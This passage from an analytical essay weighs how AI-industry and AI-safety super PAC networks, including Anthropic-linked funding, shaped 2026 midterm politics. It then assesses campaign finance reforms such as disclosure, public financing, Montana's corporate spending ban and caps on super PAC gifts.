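| Volunteers | Time | No |
| Researchers | Expertise | Only if funders shape their findings |
| Nonprofit advocacy groups | Paid staff and contacts | Partly, depending on who funds them |
| Large super PAC donors | Money | Yes |
| Anthropic | Money and technical knowledge | Yes |

A volunteer who was calling legislators about AI in 2024 did not lose the right to do so when Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit in 2026. But volunteers who campaign for Public First's candidates, or cite its victories as evidence of public support, share some responsibility for how the network operates.

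The nonprofits are the hardest group to classify. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of the company back organizations that warn about AI's possible harms. Readers should know this when a group presents itself as independent. But an ally of Anthropic may fund such a group because they share its fears, and a warning can be correct whoever paid for it. A better test of independence is whether the group ever takes positions that would hurt its funders. The same test applies to research groups that AI investors support. Some researchers were warning about advanced AI long before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in early 2021, so the company's money can't explain their views.

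A super PAC doesn't have to depend on a few rich people. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions that formed to oppose the industry's candidates. The group's funding base fits the ideal of an equal say better than either large network's, but it is hard to expand. Matching the $75 million from Leading the Future's four largest donors would take 1.5 million gifts of $50.

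### Would refusing to spend have been better?

Safety advocates can reply that without their super PAC network, the industry's spending would have gone unopposed. Alex Bores would have faced $8 million in attacks without the network's help, and lawmakers elsewhere would have seen what happens to someone who writes an AI law. It is also not hypocritical to follow rules that one would like to change. A candidate can favor limits on donations and still accept legal ones, since otherwise only opponents of limits would have money.

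This is a good reason for the safety side to spend something, but it doesn't justify all of that side's spending. Safety groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The Public First network also spent about $10 million in other races. It was not answering direct attacks in those races, because Bores was the only candidate the industry network spent money to oppose. The industry may, however, have helped some opponents of Public First's candidates.

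Public First could say that politicians will believe its promise of protection only if they have seen it spend heavily. That may be true, but Fairshake's donors could defend their own large reserves in the same way. If each side needs to look stronger than the other, the reasoning sets no limit on what either should spend.

The reply also doesn't explain why Public First Action keeps its donors' names secret. It could have named them and spent just as much, unless donors who wanted anonymity had withdrawn. Some donors may have had good reason to fear trouble at work, since several known donors are employees of competing AI companies. That would be a stronger reason to withhold the names of employees who gave small amounts than the names of the largest donors.

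A group can have a good excuse for its spending and still reduce other people's influence. Suppose the swimmers find a rich patron to pay for leaflets because the developer is paying for them too. The swimmers have acted reasonably, but residents without a patron must now compete with two well-funded campaigns. The imitation argument therefore succeeds against the safety network, even if the advocates had no better option.

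### Do the two networks crowd out other issues?

The two networks can also distort politics by influencing which questions lawmakers consider:

1. AI investors, executives and employees supply most of the publicly known money on both sides.
2. Their main disputes are over preemption and the duties of developers.
3. Lawmakers have limited time and spend more of it on issues that well-funded groups raise.
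4. So jobs, energy prices and local concerns get less attention than the public would give them.

Suppose a committee in Congress has time for four hearings on AI a year. Its members' constituents want two on electricity prices, one on jobs and one on rules for developers. Lobbyists and donors from both networks keep asking about preemption, so the committee holds three hearings on that and one on electricity. Neither network opposes a hearing on jobs, but there is no time left for one.

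The Campaign Legal Center makes this kind of argument in its case study of the AI industry. It groups OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors together as "Big AI" and compares them to the oil and drug industries. The center argues that when an industry's largest companies dominate the debate over how to regulate them, they drown out everyone else. Its examples of what the public has at stake include lost jobs and income, threats to privacy, environmental harm and the use of AI to deceive voters.

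Treating Leading the Future and Public First as one bloc is misleading about who wins, because they partly cancel each other out on preemption, whereas oil companies that lobby for the same tax break reinforce one another. The study also describes the money as an effort to elect friendly candidates, which doesn't fit Anthropic's restricted gifts. But the grouping does help explain what lawmakers talk about. Both networks benefit when Congress treats rules for powerful models as the central issue, while a town worried about its electricity bills has no network of that size.

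### Mobilizing the public or activating part of it

Schier's book helps explain how so much political activity can leave most people out. It distinguishes two ways of getting people to take part. *Mobilization* means trying to bring out as many voters as possible with a broad party message, as American parties did in the late nineteenth century. *Activation* means trying to find the people most likely to help one's cause and get only them to act.

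Activation makes sense for any group with a limited budget, since contacting people who won't respond wastes money. But parties that relied on mobilization had to win over majorities, while groups that rely on activation can succeed with a small part of the public. Schier complains that these groups then present the people they have activated as if they were the whole public.

Both AI networks targeted particular audiences. Build American AI sought "left-of-center" people for its influencer campaign, according to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. On the other side, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes an effort to increase support for AI safeguards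 among Republicans and conservatives.

These campaigns don't fit Schier's description exactly, because a group that only wanted to activate its supporters would not spend $15 million on unconvinced conservatives. Trying to persuade skeptics can broaden a debate if they know who is speaking. Public First Action announced its project under its own name, but the Tech Oversight Project says the influencers' ads were undisclosed. Turnout has also recovered since Schier wrote. In the 2020 presidential election it was the highest in more than a century, so activation has not prevented broad participation in elections.

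### Candidates raised the other issues anyway

The 2026 campaign is strong evidence against the claim that the networks kept other concerns out of public debate. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) cites figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact showing that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election ads about data centers, almost all of them negative. Democrats spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. When asked for an ad that openly made a positive case for data centers, AdImpact could not find one.

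This was more than twice the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races in the whole cycle. It was about 20 times the $8.5 million that the two main networks had spent on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The AdImpact total also includes some state races. One state legislative race near Philadelphia drew more than $4 million in data center ads.

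Other counts point the same way:

- Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, cites an analysis that found more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers by late September.
- NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that from January to August the two parties spent almost equal amounts on such ads in races for Congress and governor. Both mostly complained about tax breaks and electricity bills.
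- Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for governor or federal office in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024.

The Tech Oversight Project wants Democrats to keep using this message, so its claim that the message works deserves some caution. But the ads it lists are good evidence that candidates chose their own topics rather than leaving the choice to either AI network. Some were about children, and others were about the use of AI to deny health coverage. In North Carolina, one ad attacked Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support.

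Voters also played a part. *Where all the candidates in competitive Senate races stand on data centers* (Merino, 2026) describes growing pressure on Senate candidates to address the issue. In Manhattan, Micah Lasher named "our kids, our jobs, our environment" as the issues when he declared his independence from both AI companies.

The evidence is weaker on what happens after an election. Candidates can attack data centers in October and spend the next two years negotiating over preemption. The FRONTIER Act, for example, is about frontier developers and state laws, not electricity prices. That may be partly because states regulate most electricity rates and towns decide where to allow buildings. If the new Congress holds many hearings on frontier models and few on jobs, even though candidates campaigned on both, the narrowed-agenda argument will look much stronger.

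Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast that AI industry networks may back candidates in safe seats to gain a few allies in Congress, since a handful of members can sometimes block a bill. This kind of influence works best on issues that never come up in campaign ads.

It is also unclear whether the safety side deserves the blame for a narrow agenda. If Public First disappeared, Leading the Future would still ask Congress to preempt state laws. The safety network's opposition to preemption could leave room for a broader agenda, because states that keep their power to regulate AI can use it on jobs, children or other matters that neither network put first.

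### Disclosure and coordination rules

Campaign finance reform would address the objection more generally than asking one side to stop spending. The Campaign Legal Center proposes fuller disclosure, better enforcement of super PACs' independence and an end to unlimited election spending. A reform answers the objection only if it reduces the unequal influence of large donors on both sides.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to defend in court. The Brennan Center points out that the Supreme Court held 8–1 in *Citizens United* that the government may require political spenders to name their donors. Two proposed laws, the DISCLOSE Act and the Honest Ads Act, would require every group that spends on federal campaigns to name its major donors and would extend the rules to online ads.

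Such a law would affect both nonprofits but would reveal more about the safety network's election money, because most of it passed through Public First Action. It would not make influence more equal. The public already knows which four people funded Leading the Future, and those donors could still give just as much. Disclosure would mainly help voters and lawmakers decide how much attention to give the groups.

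Stricter coordination rules would also do little, although the current rules and their enforcement need fixing. The Campaign Legal Center (2023) found that the FEC had virtually never enforced the existing rules. The FEC has also allowed outside groups to coordinate door-to-door canvassing with candidates, which the center is challenging in court (Campaign Legal Center, *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights Coordinated Spending on Canvassing*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down federal limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on party spending in federal elections*), so the law is becoming less strict.

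Coordination matters most when a group is helping a candidate. Leading the Future could run ads against Bores without speaking to any of his rivals, so even perfect enforcement of the coordination rules would not have removed the threat to other lawmakers.

### Public financing

Public financing gives candidates public money for their campaigns, for example by matching small donations or giving every voter a voucher to assign to a candidate. This makes candidates less dependent on rich donors and lets people with little money contribute to campaigns, which is now the least representative kind of political activity.

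Suppose a House district has 500,000 adults, each with a $50 voucher, and 5% of them use theirs. Candidates would receive $1.25 million in all. That is far less than the $8 million Leading the Future spent against Bores, but it could pay for some ads in reply. If public money cut the damage of an attack by half or more, lawmakers in the earlier example would have little reason to stay quiet.

Public First offers politicians much the same protection, but politicians may feel they owe it something in return. Voucher money would come from constituents and would be equally available to a lawmaker whom Public First opposed. Vouchers would not stop anyone else from spending, so a billionaire could still outspend a publicly funded candidate several times over. Intense minorities would also keep some advantage, because safety volunteers could collect vouchers from their neighbors, though only after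 persuading them.

### Corporate bans and caps on gifts

Initiative 194, which Montana voters passed in November 2026 with 65% of the vote, makes it illegal for corporations to spend money to influence elections (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending*). It also covers nonprofits and unions. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress devised the legal theory behind it. States create corporations and decide what powers to give them, so Moore argues that a state can leave out the power to spend on elections (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*).

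Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, thinks the courts will reject this because a state can't make a company give up its constitutional rights in exchange for incorporation. The Supreme Court struck down an older Montana ban in 2012. Opponents filed a federal lawsuit against the new ban on election day, and a similar law in Hawaii faces two lawsuits.

Even if the initiative survives, its neutral-sounding rule would close most of the safety network's usual funding route and barely affect the industry network. The initiative exempts individuals and political committees, so Greg Brockman could still give millions to a super PAC, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz could give in their own names instead of through their company. Moore concedes that the measure won't stop Elon Musk from writing a "big fat check." By contrast, the safety network's Public First Action is a nonprofit, so it could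 no longer fund its super PACs' work in elections that the law covers.

A cap on gifts to super PACs would affect both sides more evenly. Under the $5,000 yearly limit that applied before *SpeechNow*, Leading the Future's four largest donors could have given a total of $40,000 over two years instead of $75 million. Raising $75 million would have required 7,500 people to give the maximum. Amodei, Michael Cohen and Peter Lofgren would have faced the same limit. Maine has passed such a cap, and a federal appeals court heard arguments about its constitutionality in July 2026 (Miller 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*).

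Overturning *Citizens United* by itself would do less than many of its critics expect. It would let Congress ban corporate election spending again, and it might lead the courts to overturn *SpeechNow* too. Both changes could matter a great deal, since outside spending rose from $144 million in 2008 to more than $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Center for American Progress' *Undoing Citizens United and Reining In Super PACs*. But *Buckley* would still protect individuals' independent spending, so a billionaire who could no longer fund a super PAC could buy the same ads personally. Limiting that spending would require the Court to abandon part of *Buckley* or the country to amend the Constitution.

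| Reform | Effect on the industry network | Effect on the safety network | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure | Build American AI names its major donors | Public First Action names its major donors | Unlimited gifts |
| Stricter coordination rules | Small | Small | Attack ads |
| Public financing | Its attacks do less damage | Its help matters less | Unlimited outside spending |
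| A ban like Montana's | Small, since its donors can give as individuals | Large, since its nonprofit supplies most of the money | Gifts from rich individuals |
| Cap on gifts to super PACs | Very large | Very large | Ads that rich people buy themselves |
| Overturning both *Citizens United* and *Buckley*'s protection of individual spending, then capping both | Very large | Very large | Volunteering and lobbying |

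Only caps on large donations and spending come close to answering the fairness version of the objection for both sides, but they would restrict speech that some voters find useful. None of the reforms would give either side a mandate.

A congressional cap on election spending would not limit lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that AI companies sharply increased their lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Under a cap, they could put more of their money into lobbying, and Anthropic could do so as easily as OpenAI.
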